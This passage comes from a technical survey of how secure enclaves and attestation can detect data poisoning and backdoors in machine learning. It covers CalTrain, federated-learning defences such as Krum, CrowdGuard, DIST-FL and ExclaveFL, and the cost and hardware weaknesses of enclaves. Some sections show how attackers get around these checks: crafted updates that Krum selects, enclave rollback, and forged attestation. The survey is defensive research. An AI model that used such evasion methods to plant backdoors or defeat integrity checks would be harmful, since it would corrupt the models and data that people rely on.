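To test the tracing, Gu and colleagues used a backdoored face-recognition model and poisoned photographs that other researchers had released. The model identified faces with a stamp in the bottom right corner as a male actor, whose VGG-Face photographs they had checked by hand. They combined the poisoned photographs with the actor's original training set, then looked up the nine training photographs closest to each stamped test picture. The paper illustrates three of these queries.

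| Person in the stamped picture | Nine closest training photographs |
|---|---|
| The actor himself | All from his original training set |
| A film director | All poisoned |
| An actress | Poisoned photographs and three mislabelled pictures of women |

The model identified the actor correctly, so his result is not a failure. Gu and colleagues conclude that both the attack and accidental labelling errors caused the model's mistake with the actress. That is plausible, but a training example's closeness to an input does not prove that it caused the error. They could have tested this by removing the nine photographs and similar ones and retraining the model.

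The paper describes the tracing as accurate and precise but gives no true-positive or false-positive rate. Its other evidence is a plot in which the poisoned training photographs mostly overlap with the stamped test pictures and lie apart from the actor's ordinary photographs. The test used a ready-made model, so it covered the records and the search but not training in the enclave.

### Weaknesses of the design

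CalTrain acts only after somebody has noticed a wrong prediction. If a backdoor lets a fraudulent tax return through, nobody may notice. The enclave that creates the records could check earlier, before releasing the model, by running activation clustering or spectral signatures, which use the same kind of information as the stored representations. Memory would have been tight in 2018, because a table of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 8,192 numbers each takes about 164 MB at four bytes per number. The face-recognition representations had only 2,622 numbers each, so a table for 1,000 photographs would take about 10 MB.

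The researchers tested one attack, which used a conspicuous stamp. Attackers have since learned to keep the representations of poisoned and clean examples from separating, and in such an attack the closest records might include many clean ones. The search always returns some neighbours, so a person has to judge whether they look suspicious.

The secrecy is also incomplete because contributors reveal the labels of their encrypted examples, and a hospital's labels would be a list of diagnoses. Gu and colleagues argue that someone who steals the stored representations cannot turn them back into images without the first layers of the model. But every contributor can decrypt those layers, and the researchers simply expect contributors not to share the full model with the server's operator. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use.

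Because of a licensing restriction, the prototype assumed that attestation had already taken place. A working system could not skip that step.

Finally, an investigation depends on the suspects' cooperation. The hash prevents a contributor from handing over different data, but the contributor can still refuse or claim to have deleted the originals. Even a matching image shows only whose account supplied it. The contributor may have planted the poison, made an honest mistake or had its computers hacked.

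### A proposal to clean labels inside SGX

Ghiassi and colleagues proposed in 2019 to run their whole learning system inside SGX, including the part that filters wrong labels. With this design, bad examples could be discarded before the model learned from them. They named three obstacles:

- A program in an enclave cannot make system calls, the requests by which programs ask the operating system to open a file or use the network. It has to leave these to untrusted software outside, which is awkward when the data are spread over many machines.
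- The newest server processors of the time offered at most 256 MB of encrypted memory, so the system would have to load only the data needed for the current step.
- Enclaves on phones and servers differ so much that a design suited to one may be slow, wasteful or less secure on another.

RAD Duo already processes data in batches, which reduces the memory it needs. But a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images takes about 123 MB if each colour value is a four-byte number, and the enclave would also have to hold two networks and their intermediate results. The researchers did not run RAD Duo or CopyNet in an enclave, so the paper doesn't show how fast either would be there.

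System calls have since become less of a problem. In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple*, Lee, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2020) run unmodified programs written with PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, inside SGX. They use Graphene, a small substitute for the operating system, which handles most system calls within the enclave. It passes the rest to the real operating system and checks the answers for signs of manipulation. Enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine avoid much of the difficulty.

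The proposal does not address the role of the human expert. QAL sends its most uncertain examples to an expert, and CopyNet learns from experts' corrections, so the experts have to see data that the enclave is supposed to hide. The hospital that owns a scan could supply the expert, but a dishonest hospital would then be correcting data it had poisoned itself.

*INTCC* (2026) describes a possible compromise for people who prepare data for fine-tuning language models. The system shows them previews with personal details automatically masked, so they can understand the structure of the data and debug their code. A reviewer might also notice a nonsensical answer in a preview. The security tests covered data theft, attempts to reconstruct the data and tampering by the cloud provider, but not poisoning.

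### Checking data before accepting them

An enclave can also check a dataset before anyone trains on it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (Chakraborty, Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system that a smart-city data exchange already uses. The data owner uploads encrypted sensor readings and a description of their format. The enclave computes six scores without revealing the readings to the assessor, and the owner receives an encrypted report.

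Three scores measure whether readings arrive regularly, how many gaps between them are unusual and how many readings are duplicates. The others measure missing fields, unexpected fields and values of the wrong type. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. For regularity, the system takes the most common gap between readings, m, and computes the relative error of each gap x as e = |x − m|/m. The score is

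sum of (1 − 2e) over gaps with e ≤ 0.5, divided by (number of those gaps + sum of 2e over the other gaps).

Suppose a sensor usually reports every ten minutes, and five successive gaps are 10, 10, 10, 12 and 30 minutes. The errors are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 2. The top of the fraction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 3.6 and the bottom is 4 + 4 = 8, so the score is 0.45.

These checks can find a broken sensor or a faulty connection, but they cannot verify that a reading is true. A thermometer that sent an invented temperature every ten minutes in the correct format would get a perfect score on all six. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that measuring accuracy would require outside reference data, which their design excludes. The system cannot yet handle live data, and the enclave's resources limit the size of the dataset.

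Data buyers want to know whether a dataset is useful before they pay, but once a seller shows them the data, they no longer need to buy it. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The buyer learns how well the data perform on the buyer's own task. The protocol also checks a hash of the data, so that a seller cannot have a good dataset tested and then deliver a different one. Peng and colleagues chose cryptography over enclaves because enclaves require trust in the hardware and are open to side-channel attacks.

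When there are several sellers, Shapley values divide the credit among them. A seller's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding that seller's data, taken over every order in which the sellers could join. Suppose accuracy is 50% with no data, 80% with A's data, 46% with B's and 76% with both. Adding A's data raises accuracy by 30 points whether A joins first or second, and adding B's lowers it by 4 points either way. A's value is therefore 30 and B's is −4, which means B's data are harmful.

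*ZK-Value* (2026) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The operator of a data market computes approximate Shapley values and proves that they follow correctly from the datasets the sellers and buyer committed to in advance. On 12 datasets, the approximation's AUC was within 0.033 of the exact version's. The proofs hide the data from the other parties, but the operator needs access to it to compute the values.

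A low or negative value is a useful warning of poor data but, like RONI, would probably miss a backdoor. The detector remains the weak point even inside an enclave. The best filter tested in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* missed most of the poisoned data.

A contributor may also want proof that the trainer acted on the result of a check. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate to which the trainer can add records that can't later be erased. Anyone checking the certificate can ask whether a particular example was used in training. The method can expose examples that the trainer secretly added or left out if both the data and the model are public, but only secret additions if just the model is.

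Any check must also send a result out of the enclave, and that result can reveal private data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) studies generative models that run in an enclave on several parties' confidential inputs, such as two lists of flagged bank accounts, and warns that the models can leak those inputs through their answers. A language-model judge could also leak private data if it explained why it had rejected a hospital's record. A plain "accept" or "reject" reveals much less, but an attacker who can submit data repeatedly could still use the verdicts to find poisoned data that passes.

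## Enclaves and poisoning in federated learning

CalTrain requires every contributor to upload its encrypted examples to one enclave. Some organisations will not let their data leave their own computers even in encrypted form. Federated learning is designed for them: the participants, called clients, keep their data and send only model updates to a server. In each round, the server sends out the current model G. Each of n clients trains it further on its own data, which produces a local model L_i, and the server computes the next model as

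G + (1/n) × the sum of (L_i − G) over all clients.

The difference L_i − G is the client's update.

The server has no images, labels or losses, so it cannot run confident learning or activation clustering. It has only one long list of numbers from each client, and even honest clients' lists differ, because a children's hospital and a cancer clinic train on different patients. Some systems hide these lists from the server too, since attackers have inferred facts about the training data from them. In one scheme, clients add random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one hospital adds 7 to a parameter and another subtracts 7, the server gets the correct sum but neither hospital's value. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) points out that this masking is incompatible with the leading backdoor defences.

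A dishonest client controls the computer that does the training, so besides poisoning its data, it can change the training program or alter its update before sending it. With ten clients, an attacker that multiplies its update by ten moves the shared model by the whole change instead of a tenth of it. A careful attacker trains the backdoor while keeping the model close to an ordinary one, an attack known as constrain-and-scale. Checking only the client's data or only the training program would not catch both poisoned data and tampered updates.

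### Robust aggregation in the server's enclave

If the server has an enclave, clients can encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave can then compare individual updates and release only the combined model. It can use robust aggregation instead of a plain average to limit the influence of unusual updates.

Krum is a widely used rule of this kind. Mondal, More and colleagues (2021), in *FLATEE*, give its score for an update V_i as

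the sum of ‖V_i − V_j‖² over the n − k − 2 updates V_j that are closest to V_i,

where n is the number of updates and k the number of malicious ones the server wants to withstand. Krum adopts the single update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages the n − k updates with the lowest scores. The guarantee holds only if 2k + 2 < n, so five clients are enough to withstand one attacker.

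Suppose five clients each send an update of two numbers, and client E is malicious. With n = 5 and k = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| B | (2, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| C | (2, 2) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| D | (4, 2) | 4 and 5 | 9 |
| E | (9, 9) | 74 and 98 | 172 |

Krum selects B's update. Multi-Krum discards E's and averages the other four, which gives (2.25, 1.5). A plain average of all five would be (3.6, 3).

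Now suppose E knows roughly what the others will send and submits (2, 1.5) instead. Its squared distance from both B and C is 0.25, so its score is 0.5, the lowest of the five, and Krum selects the attacker's update. Multi-Krum keeps it too and discards D, an honest client with unusual data. Such a small change could hardly do any harm in a model with two parameters, but a neural network may have millions, and small changes to many of them can add up to a backdoor. Koh and colleagues exploited the same weakness in data filters that measure distance.

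Several designs put a rule like this inside an enclave. In FLATEE, clients train in their own enclaves, add random noise to their models and send them encrypted to the server's enclave, which runs Multi-Krum. Mondal and colleagues presented FLATEE as a conference poster, without an implementation or measurements, and describe their handling of poisoned data as preliminary. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, SEAR, in which clients attest the server's SGX enclave before sending it their encrypted updates. SEAR is meant to handle Byzantine clients, which may deviate from the procedure in any way.

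### What the server's operator can still do

An enclave depends on the machine's operator for its network connection and storage. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious operator could use this dependence to attack a single aggregation enclave. The operator cannot read or forge the clients' messages but can withhold them. The operator can also restart the enclave from an old copy of its saved state, as a user could to reset the query count in MLCapsule. The enclave then repeats the round without detecting that it has already run it.

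Together, these two powers let the operator learn an individual client's update. Suppose three clients send the values 2, 4 and 9 for some parameter, and the enclave releases the average, 5. The operator rolls the enclave back, withholds the third client's message and gets a new average of 3. The operator can then calculate the third client's value as 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. Krum is also vulnerable, because its result is always one client's update. If the result changes when the operator leaves out a client, that client's update was the earlier result.

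The operator can also help a poisoning attack by dropping honest clients. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, Krum's condition holds because 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 is less than 20. If the operator drops ten honest clients, only 10 clients remain, so the condition fails and Krum's guarantee no longer applies.

DIST-FL replaces the single server with 2f + 1 servers, each with enclaves, and tolerates up to f malicious operators. In each round:

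1. The servers use a shared random number to choose the clients, so no operator can pick them.
2. The chosen clients train and send their encrypted updates to the servers.
3. One server, the leader, tells the others which updates it has received, and they send it any that it lacks.
4. The leader's enclave combines the updates only after at least f + 1 servers have confirmed, which means at least one honest server has.
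5. The servers record the result in a shared ledger that only allows additions, so nobody can replace it by running the round again.

With five servers, for example, two could be malicious and three would have to confirm. Wu and colleagues simulated an operator who let through only 20 updates per round instead of 50, and another who left out every client with a certain kind of image, such as trucks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its second row covers only the kind of image the operator tried to exclude.

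| Attack | CIFAR-10, one enclave | CIFAR-10, DIST-FL | FEMNIST, one enclave | FEMNIST, DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients | 72.0 | 86.6 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Selected clients left out | 12.5 | 84.0 | 15.2 | 81.6 |

Training to about 84% accuracy took around 2,350 seconds with DIST-FL and 1,210 with one enclave. The design also needs operators who are unlikely to collude, since five servers run by one company offer little protection against that company.

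Wu and colleagues leave malicious clients out of scope. They write that standard robust aggregation inside the enclave can easily handle them, but other researchers' tests of Krum, a robust aggregation method, do not support this.

### Clients that test one another's models

A server that compares lists of numbers cannot see how a model behaves on real data. The clients have real data, but sending them one another's models would let them infer private facts from those models. CrowdGuard, which Rieger and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024, has the clients test the models inside enclaves:

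1. Each client trains its local model and sends it encrypted to the server's enclave.
2. The server's enclave sends all the local models to an enclave on each client's machine, after checking that enclave by remote attestation.
3. The client's enclave runs the client's own examples through the old shared model and through every new local model, and records the output of every layer.
4. It measures how far each model's outputs have moved from those of the shared model, and votes against models that behave abnormally.
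5. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the rejected models and averages the rest.

The clients do not need examples with the trigger. Rieger and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor also changes how the hidden layers respond to ordinary inputs, even if the final predictions stay the same. To make these changes stand out, the enclave divides each model's movement by the movement of the client's own model, subtracts one and squares the result, keeping its sign. Suppose that at one layer the client's own model has moved by 2, another honest model by 2.2 and a poisoned one by 4. The ratios are 1, 1.1 and 2, and the scores are 0, 0.01 and 1.

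The enclave calculates such scores for every layer and class, using both the straight-line distance and the angle between outputs, and compresses them to one number per model. If all the models are honest, these numbers should be spread similarly above and below their median. If statistical tests show a significant difference between the two sides, the enclave splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again. Repeating this lets it find several different backdoors in one round.

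Attestation keeps the models secret, but a malicious client can still distort its votes by feeding its enclave false examples. A simple majority vote would be fragile, because if 49 of 100 clients were malicious, one mistaken vote by an honest client would produce a tie over a poisoned model. The server's enclave therefore splits the clients into two groups by how similarly they voted on the whole set of models, and keeps the larger group. It then adopts the most common complete set of votes in that group.

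In the main comparison, nine of 20 clients used the constrain-and-scale attack to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. Different clients held different classes of image. The median rule in the table takes the middle value of each parameter.

| Defence | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
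| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

Krum made the attack worse by selecting one of the poisoned models as the global model. Its guarantee did not apply, because it requires more than 2 × 9 + 2 = 20 clients and there were not that many. The median rule stopped the backdoor but left the model no more accurate than guessing.

CrowdGuard detected every poisoned model and accepted every honest one, so its true-positive and true-negative rates were both 100%. It had the same rates in nearly all the other tests, which used CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, 10, 20 or 100 clients, and up to 49% poisoned models. The clients' data ranged from similar to completely different. The exception was the first round of training from random parameters. Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, although their table of results implies that it rejected every one. The backdoor had no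 effect in that round, and CrowdGuard caught the attackers in the next.

These results are excellent, but most tests involved only 20 models, and both datasets consist of small, simple images. The tests included attackers who knew the defence, some of whom imitated the layer outputs of an honest model. This imitation worked only on the attackers' own data, not on the other clients' data. The same team designed these attacks and the defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, as Carlini and Wagner showed for detectors of altered images.

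CrowdGuard also requires an honest majority in every round. Using only a sample of clients as checkers would save work, but the sample might contain a malicious majority. Checking 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds in an SGX enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor without an enclave and 12.8 seconds with a GPU. Every client checks every model, so if the time grows in proportion to the number of models, each of 100 clients would need about two and a half minutes per round. This checking time is acceptable for a few hospitals but less so for thousands of phones.

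### Proof that a reading came from the sensor

A server can require proof of how each client produced its update, instead of judging the update after it arrives. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) does this for small devices such as electricity meters, which attackers can often infect with malware.

They build on proofs of execution, in which a device shows that it ran a particular function from start to finish and that the function produced a particular result. Earlier versions worked only for functions that took no outside input and did not depend on previous runs. Training needs outside input and data from previous runs, because the device receives the shared model from the server and trains it on readings collected over days. The new version, a stateful proof of execution, also covers the server's input and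 the stored data.

The system, SLAPP, uses ARM TrustZone-M, which divides a small processor into a secure part and an ordinary part. Ordinary software cannot change anything in the secure part. The process has three stages:

1. **Setup.** The device proves that it has emptied its training dataset.
2. **Collect.** At the server's request, the approved sensor program takes a reading and adds it to the dataset. The secure part stores a hash of the new dataset.
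3. **Train.** The secure part checks that the dataset still matches the hash. The approved program then trains the model without interruption, and the secure part signs the result together with a hash of the code and the server's input.

If malicious software changes a reading between collection and training, the hash no longer matches and the device cannot produce a valid proof. If the software alters the finished update, the signature check fails. The server can therefore reject the update without seeing the readings, even if most devices are infected.

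Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built a prototype on a board with 256 KB of working memory and used it to train a tiny network to forecast electricity use. The proof added about 0.6 seconds (2.6%) to 23 seconds of training, and the overhead was around 3% at worst. Both simulated attacks, one on the stored readings and one on the trained model, failed. The guarantee covers only software attacks and assumes that the approved programs have no exploitable bugs.

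### Proof that training ran as agreed

Zhang and colleagues' system, Sentinel, monitors training on larger devices. The server's owner adds instructions to the training program that report each important step to a recorder in the device's secure hardware. The recorder logs the path the program takes through its code and how it uses critical variables. The learning rate and the loaded dataset must stay unchanged, and the model's parameters may change only through the normal training step. At the end of the round, the secure hardware signs the log, the update and a fresh number from the server. The server accepts the update only if the log matches the expected course of training.

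The researchers simulated 100 clients and attacked in two ways, by diverting the program to a malicious training step and by replacing the finished update. In all eight backdoor tests, the attack succeeded 0% of the time against Sentinel and 97.8 to 99.9% of the time against Krum. The attacks appear to be based on ones designed to defeat Krum, which may explain why Krum did worse than plain averaging. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, Sentinel increased training time by 8.7 to 20.0% and memory use by less than 1%.

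A score of 0% is expected here, because both attacks interfered with the process that Sentinel records. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel also reduces data poisoning, but it protects the dataset only once the program has loaded it. A client that changes the labels before loading would still produce a normal log. SLAPP closes this gap for sensor readings by covering their collection too.

### A signed record of every step

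Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024), in *ExclaveFL*, extend the record to the whole training process, including the server. They argue that federated learning does not need enclaves to keep secrets, because the data stay with their owners and added noise can protect the updates. Many known attacks on enclaves steal keys from protected memory and use them to impersonate the enclave. The researchers therefore propose the exclave, which guarantees that code runs unaltered but keeps no secrets in its memory. CrowdGuard, by contrast, depends on its enclaves to hide the models.

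In ExclaveFL, each task, such as training a local model, adding noise or combining updates, runs in its own exclave. The hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the task's code, inputs and outputs. The hash of a dataset also serves as the client's commitment to that data. The participants publish these statements in a ledger that nobody can edit.

After training, an auditor links the statements into a graph by matching the output of each task to the input of the next. Suppose a client's training task reports an output with hash 7f, but the server's combining task lists an input with hash c2 that no task produced. Somebody must have replaced the update on the way. The auditor can also see from the graph whether a client switched datasets between rounds, skipped the noise or ran different code, and whether the server repeatedly left out one client. DIST-FL tries to prevent the server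 from leaving clients out, while ExclaveFL detects it afterwards.

No processor yet offers exclaves, so Guo and colleagues used virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP instead. ExclaveFL was up to 9% slower than unprotected training for the medium-sized and large models, including the language model GPT-2. It was 29% slower for LeNet, a small image classifier that trains so quickly that fixed overheads take up a larger share of the total time.

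### Approved code with false data

A client that runs approved code on false data passes these checks. If a hospital falsified its diagnoses before training began, ExclaveFL's ledger would contain a valid commitment to the false labels. An auditor could detect the change only by comparing that commitment with one made when the labels were correct. SLAPP could not help either, because the labels come from a radiologist, not a sensor.

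Guo and colleagues suggest that a client could run an outlier filter in an exclave before training and prove that it did so. This would again give a detector access to the examples without showing them to anyone else. Confident learning or activation clustering could run the same way. But the client would have both the data and the filter's code, so it could test poisoned examples in private until some passed.

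Sensors have a similar weakness. If somebody held a heater next to a thermometer, SLAPP would correctly prove that the approved program had recorded the high temperature. Signed cameras likewise cannot detect a staged scene. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude such physical attacks and suggest adding robust aggregation to limit the harm, though they did not test the combination. It could work better than robust aggregation alone, because the proofs would prevent attackers from adjusting their updates to resemble honest ones. An attacker who must heat each thermometer in person is also less likely to control a large share of the devices than one who can infect thousands over the internet.

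## Measurements of what enclaves cost and how they fail

An enclave can in principle run any detector, including a filter that screens a client's private data before training, but some detectors need far more memory and computing power than early enclaves had. Newer hardware has removed most of that limit, but researchers have found cheap ways to break its security, which weakens any claim that depends on an enclave's signed report.

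### What each kind of detector needs

The table groups detectors by what they need. The last column is inferred from those needs, because performance studies of enclaves have mostly timed language models. One exception is CrowdGuard, whose checks took 63% longer in an SGX enclave than on the same kind of processor without one.

| Detectors | What they need | Hardware that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
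| Label counts, word counts, Semgrep | Only the labels or the text, plus a trusted dataset for word counts | Any enclave, working in batches |
| Brodley and Friedl filter, confident learning | Labels and repeated training | CPU enclave for small models, protected GPU for deep networks |
| Small-loss rule, area under the margin, Telltale | Each example's loss or margin during training | The enclave that trains the model |
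| RONI, source filter | Repeated training and a clean reference set | CPU enclave, for small models only |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | A trained model and every example's representation | Protected GPU with a protected virtual machine |
| Sever, influence functions | A gradient for every example, plus a clean reference set for influence functions | Protected GPU, with compressed gradients for large models |
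| Confusion training | Repeated training and a clean reference set | Protected GPU |
| STRIP | Clean images and up to 100 extra predictions per input | Protected GPU |
| Language-model judge | A language model that reads every example | One protected GPU, or several for a large model |

### Fitting the data into memory

Suppose a developer wants to run spectral signatures on one million documents, and the network represents each document by 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. The representations take up

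1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8.2 GB,

about 64 times the 128 MB of protected memory in early SGX processors. An SGX enclave that runs out of protected memory has to move data to ordinary memory and verify it when it comes back, which is slow. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, describe how designers split large datasets into small batches to stay within the limit.

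Spectral signatures can work in batches because the method needs only the average and covariance of the representations, which the enclave can compute from running totals. For example, if the representations are the single numbers 1, 3 and 5, the enclave adds each one to a total as it arrives, adds its square to a second total, and deletes it. The totals end at 9 and 35, so the average is 9/3 = 3 and the variance is 35/3 − 3² ≈ 2.67.

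With 4,096 numbers per representation, the total of squares becomes a matrix with one entry for every pair of numbers. At four bytes per entry, it takes up

4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes = 67 MB,

however many documents there are. The enclave then finds the direction in which the representations vary most, and goes through the documents again to score them.

With 128 MB of memory, the developer had little choice but to compute the covariance with a one-pass algorithm, which goes through the data once and keeps only running totals. Even then, two covariance matrices would not fit, so the enclave would have to handle one class at a time.

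Other detectors need very different amounts of memory. The area under the margin requires only one running total per example, or 4 MB for a million documents. Sever requires a gradient for each document, with as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with one billion parameters, that is 2 GB per document at two bytes per number, or two million gigabytes for the whole collection. No enclave or ordinary server could hold that much in memory, so the developer would have to compress the gradients or use an approximation.

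Newer hardware has far more protected memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on this hardware, notes that Intel's move from PC to server processors was meant to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. An NVIDIA B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, and Asad and Grunseid found that turning on its protection uses only 0.7 GB. The 8.2 GB of representations would take up less than 5% of one GPU's memory. The encrypted link between processor and GPU carries about 10 GB per second, so copying them would take less than a second.

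One-pass algorithms are still useful for very large collections. The representations of the 155 million documents in the earlier pretraining example would take up about 1.3 TB.

### How much speed the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, ran the same tasks with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested H100 GPUs and Intel processors at ETH Zurich, with some support from Intel. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, tested an H200 GPU. Some of these researchers work for Scontain, which makes enclave software.

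| Hardware | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, adapted software | Language-model answers | under 1% |
| One B200, standard software | Language-model answers | 34–39% |
| Eight B200s | Answers of 2,048 tokens | about 3% |
| Eight B200s | Answers of 256 tokens | about 14% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| One H100 | Language-model answers | 4–8% |
| One H200 | Answers of 128 tokens from a small model | 35–63% |
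| Intel TDX, one processor | Language-model answers | 6–11% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Language-model answers | 12–24% |
| Intel SGX, one processor | Language-model answers | 5–6% |
| Intel TDX | Document search | 6–7% |

A GPU calculates almost as fast with protection as without it, but communicating with it is slower. Encrypting each command from the processor to a B200 GPU adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, each step of writing an answer took about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Adapted software avoids most of this delay by bundling commands and by copying results in the background while the GPU keeps working.

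With several GPUs, the system also encrypts the data they exchange, and better software cannot remove the resulting overhead. Training involves many such exchanges, which explains the 10 to 13% performance loss. When Asad and Grunseid trained with less precise numbers to save time, the performance loss rose to 24% because the exchanges then made up a larger share of each step.

The loss measured on the H200 depends heavily on the set-up. Schambach and colleagues used a small model and short texts, and the loss fell from 63% to 35% as they processed more requests at once. They did not test software changes like those Asad and Grunseid made, so part of the loss may be avoidable.

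On Intel processors, the overhead grew when a job needed two processors, because data moving between them has to be encrypted and the software placed data in memory inefficiently. SGX's overhead on two processors reached 230%. A CPU enclave can still be the better choice for a small job. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a protected H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU enclave when it handled few requests at a time. The H100 also leaves its memory unencrypted.

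### Which detectors are now affordable

None of these three studies timed a detector, so what follows is inference from tasks that resemble detection.

Computing representations should be only slightly slower inside an enclave. The network processes each document once and generates no text, so it sends few commands and spends most of its time on calculations, which the protection hardly slows. The closest measured task is the document search by Chrapek and colleagues, which compared texts by their embeddings, among other methods, and lost 6 to 7% of its speed inside TDX. Activation clustering and spectral signatures would probably slow down by about as much.

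A language-model judge reads a long text and outputs a short verdict. When a model is spread over several GPUs, this kind of work slows the most in an enclave. At a 14% loss of speed, a job that takes 100 hours without protection would take about 117 hours with it. A judge small enough for one GPU should lose much less speed if it runs on adapted software. In both cases, the extra computing time is small compared with the time a language model needs to read millions of documents.

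Detectors that record losses during training would add little to the 10 to 13% by which protection already slows training, since a million examples over 100 epochs produce only 400 MB of losses at four bytes each. Confident learning with five held-out parts takes much longer, mainly because it requires five training runs. An enclave that slows each run by 13% raises the total from 5 to about 5.7 times the time of one ordinary run.

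STRIP may have gained the most from protected GPUs. Running 100 blended copies one after another through VGG-16 in an SGX enclave would have taken nearly two minutes. A protected GPU could process them together, and its overhead falls as the batch grows.

### Checking an ordinary GPU by recomputing random steps

Many GPUs still in use have no protection at all. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, let an ordinary GPU do most of the work while an enclave on the processor checks a random share of it. Their system is for private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out. Each training step works like this:

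1. The enclave sends the GPU the current model and tells it which examples to use.
2. The GPU computes the gradient and commits to it by sending it to the enclave.
3. The enclave then decides at random, with probability p, whether to compute the same gradient itself.
4. If the two gradients differ by too much, the enclave stops the training and issues no certificate.
5. Otherwise, the enclave adds the noise and updates the model.

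The GPU's operator has to commit to each result before the enclave decides whether to check it. If the operator cheats on M steps, the probability that the enclave catches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

With p = 0.1, the enclave catches a single false step 10% of the time, but 40 false steps 98.5% of the time.

In tests on language models, this took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than the same private training on a GPU without checks. Training entirely inside the processor's enclave took eight to nine times as long.

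The enclave cannot require exact agreement, because CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently. An operator could hide small changes within the permitted difference, so the enclave adds up the differences it finds and stops if the total becomes too large.

The same idea could work for a detector, though Ge and colleagues did not try it. The GPU would compute a representation of every document, and the enclave would recompute a random 10% of them. An operator who falsified the representations of 250 poisoned documents would almost certainly be caught. If the enclave checked only 1%, the chance of catching the operator would still be 92%.

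Poisoning attacks that need very few examples are harder to catch. In the CIFAR-10 test where five poisoned pictures gave a backdoor a 69% success rate, an enclave checking a tenth of the results would have only a 41% chance of catching an operator who falsified the results for all five. Ge and colleagues can tolerate a few false steps because, in their tests, cheating on up to 50 steps gave the company little benefit. The same tolerance may not be safe for a data filter, which would also have to prevent the operator from starting again after being caught, since a second or third attempt might succeed.

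This approach also does not keep the data secret, because the GPU has to read them. It would suit a company that wants to prove it screened its own data, but not a hospital that wants to hide its scans from the GPU's operator.

### What a filter can reveal by running

Encryption does not stop side-channel attacks, which exploit observable behaviour such as timing. Duy and colleagues review many that work on enclaves. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's precise timers and profiling tools in protected mode to make such attacks harder.

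A filter can reveal which examples it finds suspicious because it treats them differently. Suppose a hospital uploads 1,000 encrypted scans, and the filter writes each accepted scan to disk right after checking it. The operator cannot read the scans but can see when the filter writes. If no write follows the 37th scan, the filter probably rejected it. If the filter sends doubtful scans to a slower second check, the delay shows which scans they were.

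The operator might then learn which patients' diagnoses were in doubt. An attacker working with the operator could submit poisoned examples and see which ones passed, even if the enclave never output its results.

The filter can avoid this leak by doing the same work for every example and writing every example back at the same size, with an encrypted mark for "keep" or "drop". Training would still have to process the dropped examples, with a weight of zero, so if a filter drops 5% of the data, about 5% of the training work is wasted. This is an inference from how side channels work, since researchers do not appear to have measured such leaks from data filters.

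### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks exploit flaws in the processor, which can sometimes let an operator who controls the software around an enclave read the enclave's data, even if the filter inside has no mistakes. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reports two attacks on virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP. *SKYFALL* describes how an operator can recover traces of protected data left inside the processor. AMD gave the flaw an official vulnerability number.

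*Mior* (2026) describes a more serious attack, which interferes with how the machine sets up its memory protection. The operator can then read or change a protected virtual machine's data, or forge valid attestation reports. The operator could, for example, change a filter's threshold after the hospital had approved the code.

Attestation also depends on keys inside the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind these keys from one generation of AMD server processors, using only software.

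Protected GPUs do not avoid these problems. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with a protected virtual machine, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. NVIDIA has also published few details of the design, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

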